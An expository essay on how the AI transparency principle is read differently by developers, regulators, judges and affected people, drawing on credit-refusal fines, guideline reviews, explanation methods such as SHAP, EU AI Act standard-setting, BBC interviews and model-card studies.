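# How developers, regulators, judges and affected people read the same AI principle differently: the case of transparency

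## Transparency as a principle of responsible AI, and who has to apply it

Responsible AI is the effort to build and use artificial intelligence within ethical and legal limits. Companies, governments and professional bodies have written hundreds of guidelines for it, and most include a principle of transparency. Broadly, the principle means that people should be able to find out whether an AI system is in use, how it works, or why it produced a particular result. An engineer, a regulator, a judge and a rejected applicant need this information for different purposes, so which kind matters most depends on who has to apply the principle.

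In a German case from 2023, a customer applied for a credit card through a bank's online form. The bank's software combined his answers with data from outside sources and turned him down without giving a reason. According to the fullest account, the notice *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank* from Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP), the software applied criteria and rules that the bank had defined, so the bank's staff could, at least in principle, find out why he was refused. The customer, who had a good credit score and a high regular income, doubted the result and asked about it. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2023) reports that the bank gave him only generic information about credit scoring, which left him unable to challenge the decision. He complained to the data protection authority, which fined the bank 300,000 euros. Berlin's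 official website reports in *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines* (2024) that the fine is final and that the bank has paid it.

The HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), an interim report from Hamburg's data protection commissioner, describes a similar case in which a financial company was fined 492,000 euros. Its software had refused cards to several customers with good credit, and the company had not answered adequately when they asked why.

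### Where the principles came from

In responsible AI, a principle is a short, general commitment, such as "AI should be transparent", without instructions for meeting it. People are responsible for meeting that commitment. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Dignum (2022) argues that responsible AI requires the people and organisations involved to take on more responsibility, including for the choice to use AI at all. She rejects the idea that it means handing some kind of responsibility to machines.

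*Worldwide AI ethics* (Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues, 2023) collected 200 guidelines from 37 countries and found that 129 of them came out between 2017 and 2019, 61 in 2018 alone. Transparency was not among the ten most cited principles in 2014, but by 2018 it was the dominant one. Corrêa and colleagues speculate that the cause may have been the scandals of those years, including evidence of racial bias in COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, and Cambridge Analytica's use of personal data for political advertising. They also found that about 98% of the documents are soft law, which creates no legal obligation.

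In 2018 Luciano Floridi and colleagues published *AI4People*, a framework that compared 47 principles from six prominent sets, including the Asilomar AI Principles, the Montreal Declaration and a list from a House of Lords committee. Most fitted under the four existing principles of bioethics: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm), autonomy and justice. The remaining demand was to understand AI systems and hold someone to account for them. It appeared in all six sets under different names, such as "transparency" in the Asilomar list, "intelligibility" in the House of Lords report and "accountability" in a statement by the European Commission's ethics group. Floridi and colleagues made it a fifth principle, "explicability", which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. An engineer may be able to explain how a system works by examining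 the model, but who is responsible is a matter of organisation and law.

Governments adopted a similarly composite version. The principles of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, were the first intergovernmental standard on AI, and OECD (2024) counts 47 adherents after the revision of May that year. On transparency, the OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls for "meaningful information, appropriate to the context". The law firm DAC Beachcroft summarises the aims of that information:

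- a general understanding of AI systems;
- awareness that one is dealing with such a system;
- an understanding of the output, for those whom it affects;
- the means to challenge the output, for those whom it harms.

A bank could achieve the first two and leave the refused customer exactly where he was.

### What 84 guidelines meant by the word

The best-known evidence on how far AI ethics guidelines agree is a review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019). They searched link collections, Google results and reference lists for guidelines in five languages, adding new ones until April 2019. Two researchers independently coded the resulting 84 documents, and the review identified eleven principles. Transparency appeared in 73 documents, ahead of justice and fairness (68), non-maleficence and responsibility (60 each) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84.

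The figure of 73 depends on how the researchers grouped their terms. Their "transparency" category included explainability, explicability, understandability, interpretability, communication, disclosure and "showing", as well as the word itself. A guideline under which chatbots should identify themselves and one under which experts should be able to inspect models therefore each add one to the total. The researchers put "remedy", "redress" and "challenge" under justice and fairness, so the possibility of disputing a refusal, which the OECD places inside transparency, counts towards that principle instead.

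Jobin and colleagues found that the 73 documents differed widely on what developers and deployers should reveal. (A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its work, such as a bank or a benefits office.) The proposed disclosures included the use of AI, the source code, the use of data, the evidence for using AI, the system's limitations, its possible impact, who is responsible for it, and how much money has been invested in it. The intended audience also varied, with calls for non-technical explanations, which suit a lay reader, and for explanations that a human can audit, which suit a specialist. The most common justification for transparency was to reduce harm and improve AI. Other guidelines cited legal reasons or the need for trust, and a few linked transparency to participation and democracy. The proposed methods varied to some extent with the type of author. Proposals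 for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

Other reviews do not always put transparency first. Corrêa and colleagues cite Thilo Hagendorff's review of 21 documents, in which transparency appeared in 68%, while accountability, privacy and justice each appeared in 77%. In another, by Fjeld and colleagues, transparency appeared in 94% of 36 documents and fairness in all of them. Transparency is among the most common principles in all of these reviews, but its rank evidently depends on the sample and on how terms are grouped. The samples all lean towards rich countries. The United States and the United Kingdom issued 34 of the 84 guidelines in the 2019 review, and no African or South American country was represented by a document of its own.

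Jobin and colleagues mention the view that transparency is a condition for realising other ethical principles more than a principle in its own right. John Basl and Ronald Sandler develop a similar idea in the Atlantic Council's *Getting from commitment to content in AI and data ethics* (2021). Applicants need information to judge whether an organisation has treated them fairly, and to work out what to change before they apply again. Inspectors need it to check that a system complies with the law. Researchers may want to learn from the patterns a model has found, and companies hope that openness will earn trust. Nearly everyone who wants something from an AI system needs information to get it, but they need different information, which would explain why so many people endorse transparency while disagreeing about what it means.

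*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), looking back at the 84 guidelines, notes that they did not agree on how to put any principle into practice. A principle's meaning can therefore change, or drift, as it passes from the people who wrote it to legislators, developers, judges and the people who live with a system.

### Five practices under one name

Much of the confusion comes from using the word "transparency" for at least five practices. The simplest is disclosure, which means telling people that AI is in use or that it made a piece of content. For example, a shop's chat window might carry a notice that the replies come from a machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires notices of this kind, along with marks on synthetic content. Customers can't learn from such a notice how the system produces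 its replies.

Documentation means written records about a system, such as model cards (short fact sheets about a model), system cards, technical files and instructions for use. One example is the manual for a hospital's scan-reading software, which has a page on the patients for whom the software is unreliable. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* that static documents capture a system at one moment, while the system keeps changing.

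Interpretability is the degree to which a person can follow how a model turns inputs into outputs. Baker and Xiang (2023), in *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, give the example of a decision tree that picks a sport to suit the weather. Anyone can trace its branches from the forecast to the answer. People can follow simple statistical models with few variables in much the same way, but each added variable makes this harder. In a deep neural network, which has many layers of calculation, people cannot trace the steps from input to output in this way.

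For models of that kind, developers often use a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the model's output computed afterwards by a separate method. A property website that estimates a house's value and then lists what pushed the estimate up or down may be offering one. Two types come up often in discussions of transparency.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a result among the players who produced it. It treats the input features as the players and divides the difference between one output and the average output among them. For example, if a model's average house price estimate is 300,000 euros and its estimate for one house is 360,000, SHAP might attribute +50,000 to the garden, +30,000 to the location and −20,000 to the old roof.

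A counterfactual explanation states a small change to the inputs that would have changed the result, such as "With 3,000 euros more in annual income, you would have got the card." It gives the applicant something to aim for, but leaves out how the model weighed everything else.

Both types can mislead. Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) warn in *Transparency as Answerability* that a post-hoc explanation may satisfy its reader without being based on how the system reached its decision.

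Contestability, the last of these, is the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim because its records show the wrong income. The claimant points out the error, and a caseworker corrects the figure and decides again. The claimant needs a reason specific enough to dispute and an official with the authority to change the outcome, but neither of them has to understand the model.

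These practices can occur separately. The Atlantic Council report distinguishes following a decision from justifying it. A loan officer, for example, might see exactly how a scorecard took off points for an applicant's postcode and still have no good reason to offer for the deduction. Writers also differ in what they call explainable. The Atlantic Council report calls a system explainable when people can be given an explanation that they can understand as a justification. Baker and Xiang apply the word both to simple models that are understandable by design and to post-hoc methods, and Smith and colleagues list model cards among the tools of explainability.

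### Four groups and their readings

One way to resolve this confusion is to define transparency as a relation between a system and a person, as Brännström and colleagues do, rather than as a property of the system alone. They call a system transparent to someone to the degree that its structure can provide answers to that person's legitimate questions, which depend on the person's role. They worked with an AI recruitment tool that a municipality was preparing to introduce. A rejected candidate asks why they were rejected, a recruiter asks how the scores were produced, and an auditor asks whether all candidates were treated equally. A good answer for the recruiter may be of no use to the candidate. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the person can understand the answer. This is a serious omission when the person is a member of the public, though they argue that an answer has to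 exist before anyone can present it well.

Four roles matter most for the principle of transparency. Developers design, train or integrate AI systems. They have to make a system work, find its faults and hand it over to a deployer in usable condition. Regulators, who here include lawmakers, write rules for many systems at once and then have to check whether companies obey them. Judges settle one dispute at a time, on the evidence the parties bring, and have to give reasons for the result. Affected people are those a system helps to make decisions about. They have to choose whether to accept the decision, correct an error, apply again or fight it. They are not always end-users, the people who operate an AI tool themselves. In a bank, the end-user may be a clerk, while the affected person is the applicant, who never sees the screen.

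Each group has its own reading of the principle, that is, a working interpretation with four parts:

- the audience, meaning who must understand;
- the object, meaning what must be open;
- the purpose, meaning what the openness is for;
- the proof, meaning what counts as having achieved it.

The first three are close to the questions that the Atlantic Council paper says any organisation should settle before it promises transparency: to whom it owes the duty, in what form, and why. The paper adds that an organisation must also specify how it will judge whether it has kept the promise.

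Medicine went through the same process with informed consent. The general value was respect for patients' autonomy, which bioethicists turned into three conditions: the patient receives the relevant information, understands it, and decides without undue pressure. Hospital committees and professional bodies then had to work out how much information and understanding is enough, and decades later they are still revising the details. Their answers differ between an emergency ward and an ordinary clinic.

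The table outlines the four readings of AI transparency. They describe roles rather than kinds of people, since an engineer can be refused a loan like anyone else. A survey of 400 people by Smith and colleagues also found that end-users, builders and policymakers hold similar views of what transparency is for.

| Group | Audience | Object | Purpose | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Engineers and the deployer's technical staff | The model, its data and its test results | To find faults, improve the system and hand it over | A specialist can trace and reproduce the system's behaviour |
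| Regulators | Supervisory authorities, deployers and the public | Notices, records and instructions for use | To check many systems against the same rules | An inspector finds the required information complete and accurate |
| Judges | The court and both parties | The reasons and evidence behind one decision | To settle whether the decision was lawful | The reasons hold up when the other side tests them |
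| Affected people | The person concerned, usually without technical training | The grounds for that person's own result | To accept, correct, reapply or challenge | The person can act on the answer |

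## How a principle changes meaning on its way into a system

A principle passes through several groups of people before it reaches a working AI system, and each group rewrites it in terms the next can use. In the European Union, the sentence "the system shall be transparent" may pass through five steps: the principle, a legal text, a technical standard, an engineering requirement, and the document or screen that somebody reads. The table shows these steps in an invented example, in which a benefits office buys software that scores claims for fraud risk.

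| Step | Who chooses the wording | What the sentence may become |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | Expert groups, governments, companies | The system shall be transparent. |
| Legal text | Legislators | People who use the system must have enough information to interpret its output. |
| Technical standard | Committees of experts, mostly from industry | The provider supplies a system card with fields for purpose, data, accuracy and known limits. |
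| Engineering requirement | The developer's engineers and product managers | The case screen lists the three features that added most to the risk score. |
| Document or screen | Designers and the benefits office | The caseworker reads "address changes, income gaps, household size". The claimant reads "Your file has been selected for a check". |

Each row is a defensible reading of the one above, but by the last row the caseworker has three clues of uncertain value and the claimant has none.

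### From principle to screen

For *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025), Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues interviewed 14 experts in the design and regulation of AI, including members of the group that wrote the EU's ethics guidelines. The participants sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision, and discussed a real fraud-detection algorithm from the French family benefits agency from the viewpoints of a flagged claimant and the agency. They feared that the people who apply the AI Act would follow its letter but lose its spirit, which one participant described as empowering affected people to safeguard their rights.

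An expert group advising the European Commission published the guidelines in 2019. According to one member, lawyers, human rights experts and practitioners all agreed that explainability was fundamental. Another recalled that the group had adopted "something that wasn't really possible 100%" as a principle, partly because it was important for contesting decisions. The guidelines call for explanations "to the extent possible", which reflects this doubt but leaves open how much explanation is enough. They also split the claimant's problem by placing explanation under transparency and redress, meaning a way to correct a wrong decision, under accountability. A developer whose task is transparency may never get to redress. Such gaps are easy to miss at this stage because nobody has to build anything yet, and people who would build quite different systems can agree to the same wording.

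Legislators then turn the principle into duties, but they tend to leave out how to fulfil them. Schmude and colleagues point out that European laws provide for explanations without specifying whether these should cover the whole system or a single decision, or whether people should get them before or after the decision. *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) describes a similar gap in the AI Act's duty to mark AI-generated content. The Act sets four quality criteria for the marking, gives no operational definition of any of them, and refers to technical standards for the rest. Such omissions are hard to see because the vocabulary is familiar. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) observes that the Act uses the same verb for understanding a colleague's reasoning and for understanding a neural network with billions of parameters, although the two have little in common.

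Technical standards fill in what the law leaves open. According to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write standards for the AI Act. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (2026) explains that a standard should turn a transparency requirement into notices for users, system cards and logs, with specific fields and a controlled vocabulary, so that people can check and compare them. This helps inspectors, but claimants get no answer to a question that has no field. The people who choose the fields come largely from companies. In a January 2025 letter, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards.

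Companies can use these standards to show that they comply with the law, so they have little reason to compare them with the original principle. Outsiders may find the comparison difficult. CADE's *EU Ombudswoman investigates transparency in AI standards process* reports a complaint that CEN and CENELEC do not have to publish the names of the people involved or the minutes of their meetings. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on this in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). She found no maladministration and was satisfied that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them.

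Engineers need something they can build and test. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) breaks the Act's transparency article into checks, such as whether datasheets on the training data are accessible, whether users learn that they are dealing with an AI system, and whether the documents explain technical terms. The paper interprets the article as serving users, regulators and auditors, a list that does not include the claimant.

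Checks of this kind also work poorly for explanation. *In Terms of Explainability* (2026), a paper on requirements for systems that explain themselves, treats explaining as a social process in which information goes back and forth until it satisfies the person's need. A fixed list of features on a screen can't provide that exchange. But once every check passes, no open task shows what the checks left out, and the engineers may not have heard the original discussion. Varanasi and Goyal (2023) interviewed 23 practitioners from 10 organisations for *It is currently hodgepodge*. One engineer told them that conversations about values happened above their pay grade, and that someone else had cleared the ethics and specified the values by the time the project arrived.

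Designers and the deployer choose the final wording of the explanation. The developer can see that the screen shows an explanation, and the claimant doesn't know what a better one would have contained, so both may fail to report a fault. The German credit card applicant had good reason to doubt his refusal, but someone with a weaker application might have accepted the same generic answer.

The interviews are better evidence of what experts expect than of what has already happened. One participant said that nobody had implemented the AI Act yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Act still applies only in part and will take full effect in 2028. Schmude and colleagues also recruited participants partly through their own networks. What developers find practical can also affect how regulators interpret their own rules.

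### Why the meaning drifts

Vague wording often makes agreement possible. The European expert group could agree on explainability partly because the principle didn't commit anyone to a particular method or cost. Schiff, Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI*, similarly observe that company principles such as Google's "Be accountable to people" allow many interpretations. Whoever applies the principle next then has to choose one.

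Software researchers often cite the abstractness of regulations as a challenge for compliance. In Kosenkov and colleagues' review of regulatory compliance research, cited in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026), 96 of the 255 studies that reported a challenge named this one. Some vagueness is useful because it lets one rule cover many kinds of system, but it also leaves readers to interpret the rule based on their own training.

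In the 1980s the sociologists of technology Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker described interpretive flexibility, the idea that different social groups can find different meanings in the same object. Their best-known example is the high-wheeled bicycle of the nineteenth century. Athletic young men valued it as a test of skill and daring, while many others saw a machine that threw its riders. The disagreement ended when both groups accepted the lower safety bicycle with air-filled tyres. This stage is known as closure.

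Smith and colleagues apply this idea to transparency in generative AI. They suggest that closure may never come, because people use the same tools in medicine, education and creative work rather than in a single setting where one meaning could prevail. They also take up a common criticism of the theory, that it treats all groups as equals. In practice, developers and technology companies have much more influence than users over which forms of transparency become the default.

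Many of the competing meanings come from professional training. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a literature survey, distinguishes a narrow view of explainability, in which an explanation identifies the features that influenced an output, from a broad view that includes everything that makes a system more understandable to people. The survey attributes the difference to assumptions about what information is valuable.

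Lawyers may instead expect a system to support its conclusions with citations and relevant facts. *Recognizing Lawyers as AI Creators and Intermediaries in Contestability* (Mansi and Riedl, 2024) describes a study in which lawyers who worked with an explainable AI tool expected this. Many high-performing systems can't do it. Like the Atlantic Council report, Schmude and colleagues separate an account of how a system works, which they call descriptive, from a justification of its decisions or use, which they call normative. They found both kinds of expectation among their experts. The three features on the caseworker's screen provide only a descriptive account.

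Sometimes the professions use the same word for opposite things. Mansi and Riedl compare the legal scholars Babic and Cohen with the computer scientists Abdul and colleagues. Babic and Cohen call a model "interpretable" if it is designed so that people can follow it, and use "explainable" for post-hoc methods. Abdul and colleagues use "interpretable machine learning" for the post-hoc methods, and "explainable AI" as a wider term that includes them.

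Suppose a lawyer at the benefits office writes "the model must be interpretable" into the contract and has a simple scorecard in mind. A developer who learned the term from Abdul and colleagues could deliver a deep neural network with SHAP charts and believe that it met the requirement. Both could sign the acceptance form without discovering that they meant different things.

The conflict isn't simply between law and computing. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a review from the computing side, links explainability to post-hoc techniques, which is closer to Babic and Cohen's usage than to that of Abdul and colleagues. Using different words for similar things also causes trouble. Some of the experts in the 2025 interviews had barely come across the term "contestability", although they knew about appeals and redress.

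Even people who agree on a definition may replace the goal with something easier to measure. In measurement theory, construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the quality it is supposed to capture. A writing exam with only spelling questions can produce consistent marks and still have poor construct validity, because good spellers may write badly. Transparency measures can fail in the same way. If the goal is for claimants to find and dispute errors, a developer could give them decisions with known errors and count how many of the errors they find. It is much easier to count the decisions that come with a SHAP chart, but even if every decision has one, the charts may not help any claimant.

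Varanasi and Goyal found signs of this substitution in their 2022 interviews. Three of the 23 practitioners said they gave lower priority to values, such as non-maleficence, that seemed abstract and had no benchmark. Interpretability was easier to work with because it had concrete techniques such as LIME, a post-hoc method that imitates a complex model's behaviour around one output with a simpler model. Three people are too few to establish how common this is. Another participant, who researched users of a financial product, said the team had pursued transparency by adding many explanations of the model's outputs, and later realised that too many explanations led users to trust the feature inappropriately.

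A narrow reading is also usually cheaper. A standard notice costs little, but a specific answer to every claimant takes staff, time and perhaps a different model. Schmude and colleagues list the rising cost of complying with AI regulation among the limits on explainability, along with firms' reluctance to disclose trade secrets. Deadlines also encourage narrow readings. A content designer told Varanasi and Goyal about asking a more experienced colleague, a month before publication, for the "bare minimum" that the principles required.

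Schiff and colleagues discuss harsher accounts in which firms promote principles to protect their reputations and shift responsibility onto designers and experts. They accept that this may be true of some firms, but prefer to see an organisation as a set of coalitions whose members have competing aims. On this view, genuine ethical concern and commercial interest can exist in the same company, even the same project. If they are right, a principle can become much narrower without anyone planning it, through a series of small decisions that each favour the cheaper option.

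### Misunderstanding, disagreement and deliberate narrowing

The remedy for drift depends on why people read the principle differently. In a misunderstanding, they want the same thing but use words differently, as the lawyer and the developer did with "interpretable". In a reasonable disagreement, they understand each other but have good reasons to want different things. In deliberate narrowing, someone knows the principle's intended meaning but chooses a narrower one out of self-interest.

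In 1956, the philosopher W. B. Gallie coined the term "essentially contested concepts" for the concepts people disagree about most deeply. One of his examples is democracy. People use the word as praise, but they rank the parts of democracy differently. If one person cares most that voters can remove a government, and another that citizens take an active part in politics, they can't settle who is right by consulting a dictionary.

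Like democracy, transparency is a term of praise whose parts, such as inspection, reasons and the chance to object, compete for money and attention. But much of the argument about it disappears once people specify an audience and a purpose. The reasonable disagreement that remains is mainly about whom to serve first when a project can't serve everyone equally well. Developers can't wait for philosophers to resolve it. Schiff and colleagues make this point about justice. It is politically contested, but engineers have to define it in a measurable way before they can implement it.

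One way to tell the three apart is to ask each side to describe what a particular person in a single real case should be able to see or do, without using "transparent" or related words. If the descriptions match, the dispute was a misunderstanding, and a shared glossary with examples should remove most of it.

If the descriptions differ, each side can be asked whether it would keep its reading if the alternative cost no more and carried no extra legal risk. A side that would drop its reading if the extra cost disappeared is probably following its interests. People who disagree about purpose will keep theirs and can give reasons unrelated to their own convenience. Further definitions won't settle that disagreement, so someone with authority needs to hear the arguments, make a choice and record what it leaves out.

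People may not answer that question honestly, so their conduct is better evidence. Suppose a company promises customers that they will understand every decision, then argues to an inspector that the same principle requires only a notice. It evidently knows the wider reading but uses the narrower one when it has to pay for compliance. The remedy is outside inspection with penalties, because a glossary or a discussion would leave the incentive in place. High cost alone doesn't prove bad faith, however. A small charity may give short explanations because it can't afford longer ones, and openly admit this.

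Without such questions, it is easy to misjudge a case. One of the experts in the 2025 interviews recalled hearing lawyers discuss whether a software application could count as high-risk under the AI Act, and thinking that this was not the point of the rules, which were meant to safeguard certain principles. The lawyers may have missed that purpose, thought that legal certainty mattered more, or wanted to spare a client the expense, and the anecdote doesn't show which.

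### Different readings inside the BBC

Readings can diverge even when everyone works for the same organisation. For *Navigating the responsible AI landscape*, Cools (2025) interviewed 22 people at the BBC, the British public broadcaster, between September and December 2023, and held a workshop with six participants. The BBC already had written machine learning principles that covered transparency. Most of the discussion concerned recommender systems, which suggest programmes on services such as the iPlayer streaming platform. The study did not cover generative AI, because staff were not then allowed to use tools such as ChatGPT for work.

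Editorial teams connected transparency with journalistic values such as accuracy and impartiality. One editorial lead described a recommender that suggested a light-hearted programme about liposuction after a serious documentary on eating disorders. Even if a data scientist could trace exactly how the software made that match, the editors would still object to it. Technical teams wanted transparency to understand and improve their algorithms, and they kept decision logs to align their choices with those of other teams.

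Designers focused on what the audience sees, such as a "Why you're seeing this" label that leads to a short explanation. The legal department looked for documentation and audits that show compliance with data protection law. Interviewees said leaders thought about reputation, audience trust and liability, including what the BBC should not share.

Most of these differences look like reasonable disagreements about purpose, or a division of labour. Someone still had to decide how much weight to give each purpose, and staff disagreed about who that was. Some pointed to the people who set editorial policy, others to the Responsible AI team or the legal department. One designer did not know who was responsible, and another said that a responsibility shared by everyone becomes nobody's. A member of the Responsible AI team said that some colleagues did not think about explaining their use of AI until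 the prototype stage, when changes are usually harder to make.

A plain conflict of interest also came up at the workshop. A large technology company had refused to disclose the inner workings of a tool it supplied, and the legal department had to help the BBC deal with the refusal. The refusal would count as deliberate narrowing only if the supplier had also claimed to be transparent.

Cools concludes that the different interpretations create friction and inconsistency across the organisation. The study's evidence is stronger for the differences than for the friction, since several of its examples show teams explaining their work to one another and checking it. The sample included six designers but only two people from the legal department, and nobody whose listed role was in leadership or strategy, so the account of leaders' views is second-hand. No viewers took part, so the study can't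 show whether one data scientist was right to believe that most of them don't care about transparency statements and just want the content.

In January 2024 the BBC introduced a governance framework, with working groups and committees that review particular uses of AI. Staff hoped it would clarify responsibilities and bring the many separate approvals together. The interviews had ended the month before, so they can't show whether it did.

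## What developers build when asked for transparency

Developers usually make a system transparent with other technical people in mind, who need to inspect the model and its data, for example to find a fault, choose between models or connect a model to other software. Developers tend to consider the job done once they have produced something a colleague can open, such as a log, a chart, a document or the model itself.

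In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at one large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents divide a task and exchange messages. Suppose one agent looks up a customer's records, another summarises them and a third drafts a reply. If the reply contains a wrong date, the developer has to find out which agent introduced it. One participant wanted to see what each agent knew at every moment, because "that's where some corruption could happen". Others asked for logs they could follow step by step.

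Naik and colleagues derive three kinds of transparency from these interviews. Developer-focused transparency gives developers enough detail to fix faults and reproduce results. User-focused transparency means explaining in plain terms what a system can and can't do, so people know how far to trust it. Governance-focused transparency provides records for checking matters such as privacy and licences. These kinds can conflict because a full log may overwhelm a user and a simple summary may omit what an auditor needs.

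The builders recognised needs other than their own, but some would meet those needs later. One thought it was "too early" to offer broad transparency to users of multi-agent systems. Another described a catch-22 in which businesses need transparency to trust a system in the long run but at first want only proof that it works, so they may not ask for transparency until they already rely on it. All 13 builders worked for the same employer, and the study excluded senior executives, so it can't show how common these views are. The study's scheme also has no separate category for people who are affected by a system but never use it.

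### Interpretability tools and SHAP

Interpretability tools help developers find out why a model behaves as it does. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) collects cases in which this improved the system. In 2017, Koh and Liang used influence functions, which estimate how much each training example affects a model's output, to find mislabelled examples and improve accuracy. In 2025, Agia and colleagues used the same technique to remove harmful demonstrations from a robot's training data, and achieved state-of-the-art results with a third of the original data.

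Most of these tools require access to a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), so customers who reach a model only through a company's servers can't use them. Most also require a user who understands the model's internal structure, and even specialists may get little from the results. Orgad and colleagues give the example of a finding that "layers 7 and 9 interact together", which doesn't show a developer what to repair. A radiologist would need to know whether a diagnosis depends on medically relevant features of the scan.

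SHAP is easier to apply because it can work from a model's outputs alone. Suppose a model's average house price estimate is 300,000 euros. For one house with a garden in the city centre, the estimate would be 320,000 based on the garden alone, 330,000 based on the location alone, and 400,000 based on both, because a garden raises the estimate more there. If the garden is counted first, it adds 20,000 and the location adds 80,000. If the location is counted first, it adds 30,000 and the garden adds 70,000. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives 45,000 for the garden and 55,000 for the location. With more features, it averages over all possible orders, or estimates that average when there are too many to calculate.

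A developer can use these figures to spot a feature with a suspiciously large effect, such as the estate agent's phone number. But the 45,000 isn't what the owner would lose by paving over the garden, because it comes partly from a calculation that treats the location as unknown. SHAP also can't show that gardens raise prices in the real market, because it describes only the model.

Technical users can misread these charts too. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools, including SHAP, and surveyed 197. They found that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

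Later research has not solved this problem. Naik and colleagues cite evidence that imperfect explanations can make people rely on a system too much, and Orgad and colleagues cite work in which explanations did not reliably improve people's performance. In one benchmark, rewording the instructions to a language model or training it further often controlled its behaviour better than interpretability methods did. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to test whether an explanation leads someone to a better decision, and to compare it with simpler methods. At a 2025 workshop on this subject, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who objected that the findings were not actionable enough.

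### Model cards and system cards

A model card typically describes what a model is for, how its developers trained and tested it, and where it is likely to fail. It helps another developer decide whether to use the model. A system card covers a whole product, often including its safeguards and the results of safety tests. Neither can explain an individual decision, because developers write both documents before the decision happens.

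*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, as of October 2022. Only about 43% of the models had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Developers had filled in the training section on 74.3% of the cards, but the limitations section on only 17.4%, the evaluation section on 15.4% and the environmental impact section on 2.0%. Training sections often listed technical settings, which are useful to someone who wants to reproduce or adapt the model.

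Liang and colleagues also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, and compared their downloads with those of similar models. Downloads rose moderately after the cards appeared. The increase suggests that developers value the information, or at least find a well-documented model more attractive, but it doesn't show that anyone used the models more safely.

Cards have since become more common. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) found one for 66.4% of the models on Hugging Face in September 2026, but checked only that the file existed. The content still favours technical readers. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed 100 cards and found that over 90% covered the model's architecture, the computing power it needs and its test scores. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often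 superficially, and only about 20% mentioned interpretability. The cards used 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use the model, which makes them hard to compare.

The large AI companies publish much longer documents, but readers can't be sure that these describe the product they are using. A company can change a model's instructions, its safety filters or the model itself without changing the product's name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models online. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that they were using the model the company had tested. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while it replaced the underlying model several times. A developer who tests a product in March may therefore get different behaviour in June without notice.

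### Who is responsible for what the card describes

Since August 2025, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to document them. To look for the effects, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million model, dataset and demonstration app cards on Hugging Face. Only 1,394 cards mentioned the Act in a relevant way. Most of these mentions (1,129) were statements about compliance or responsibility, typically no longer than a paragraph. Some owners declared that they complied, while others said compliance was the user's responsibility. The statements focused on who was responsible and gave little detail about how anyone had met the requirements.

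The low number doesn't prove that developers are ignoring the law. A card can contain the required information without naming the Act, and companies may handle legal matters elsewhere. But some owners had clearly interpreted the rules themselves. One claimed that the Act did not treat their model as general-purpose because its threshold "targets models trained with more than 10^23 FLOPs". (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, so the threshold measures the computing used in training.) The Act's definition contains no such threshold. The figure comes from non-binding European Commission guidelines, which treat it as an indication. Even if the owner was right about the model's status, other duties could still apply, depending on how people used it. The owner may have treated the figure as the rule because engineers can check a number much more easily than a legal definition.

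Developers were assigning responsibility to the user before the Act. For *Do Responsible AI Artifacts Advance Stakeholder Goals?*, Kawakami, Wilkinson and Chouldechova (2024) interviewed 19 people who worked on AI policy in law, regulation and civil society. Each read a real document, such as a Google model card, a Meta system card or a Microsoft Transparency Note, which explains how a Microsoft AI product works and what affects its performance. Many valued the documents but worried about their effects outside the companies that wrote them.

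One participant objected to the opening of a Transparency Note, which told readers about the choices they could make when using the system. She took this to mean that users were responsible for making smart choices, and would rather have read about the choices Microsoft had made and how these limited what users could do. Another participant read a Note about software that detects emotion in text, and thought the limitations it listed were so serious that she doubted disclosing them was enough to justify selling the software. Participants also suspected that companies publish documents mainly for their more presentable models, and that company lawyers discourage recording possible harms.

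Some division of duties is reasonable, because the developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use, and a bank that uses one to screen customers knows things about them that the developer doesn't. But the "end-users" in the study by Kawakami and colleagues include people who don't use a system but are affected by it. Someone misidentified by face recognition software can't follow advice on responsible use, because they were never using it. One participant said of a model card that concentrated on accuracy, "A more accurate Big Brother isn't safer or better."

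The study records concerns rather than measured harm, and 16 of the 19 participants were in the United States. All three researchers worked at Microsoft at the time, and some people refused to take part for that reason, so the participants may have judged the industry less harshly than its critics as a whole would.

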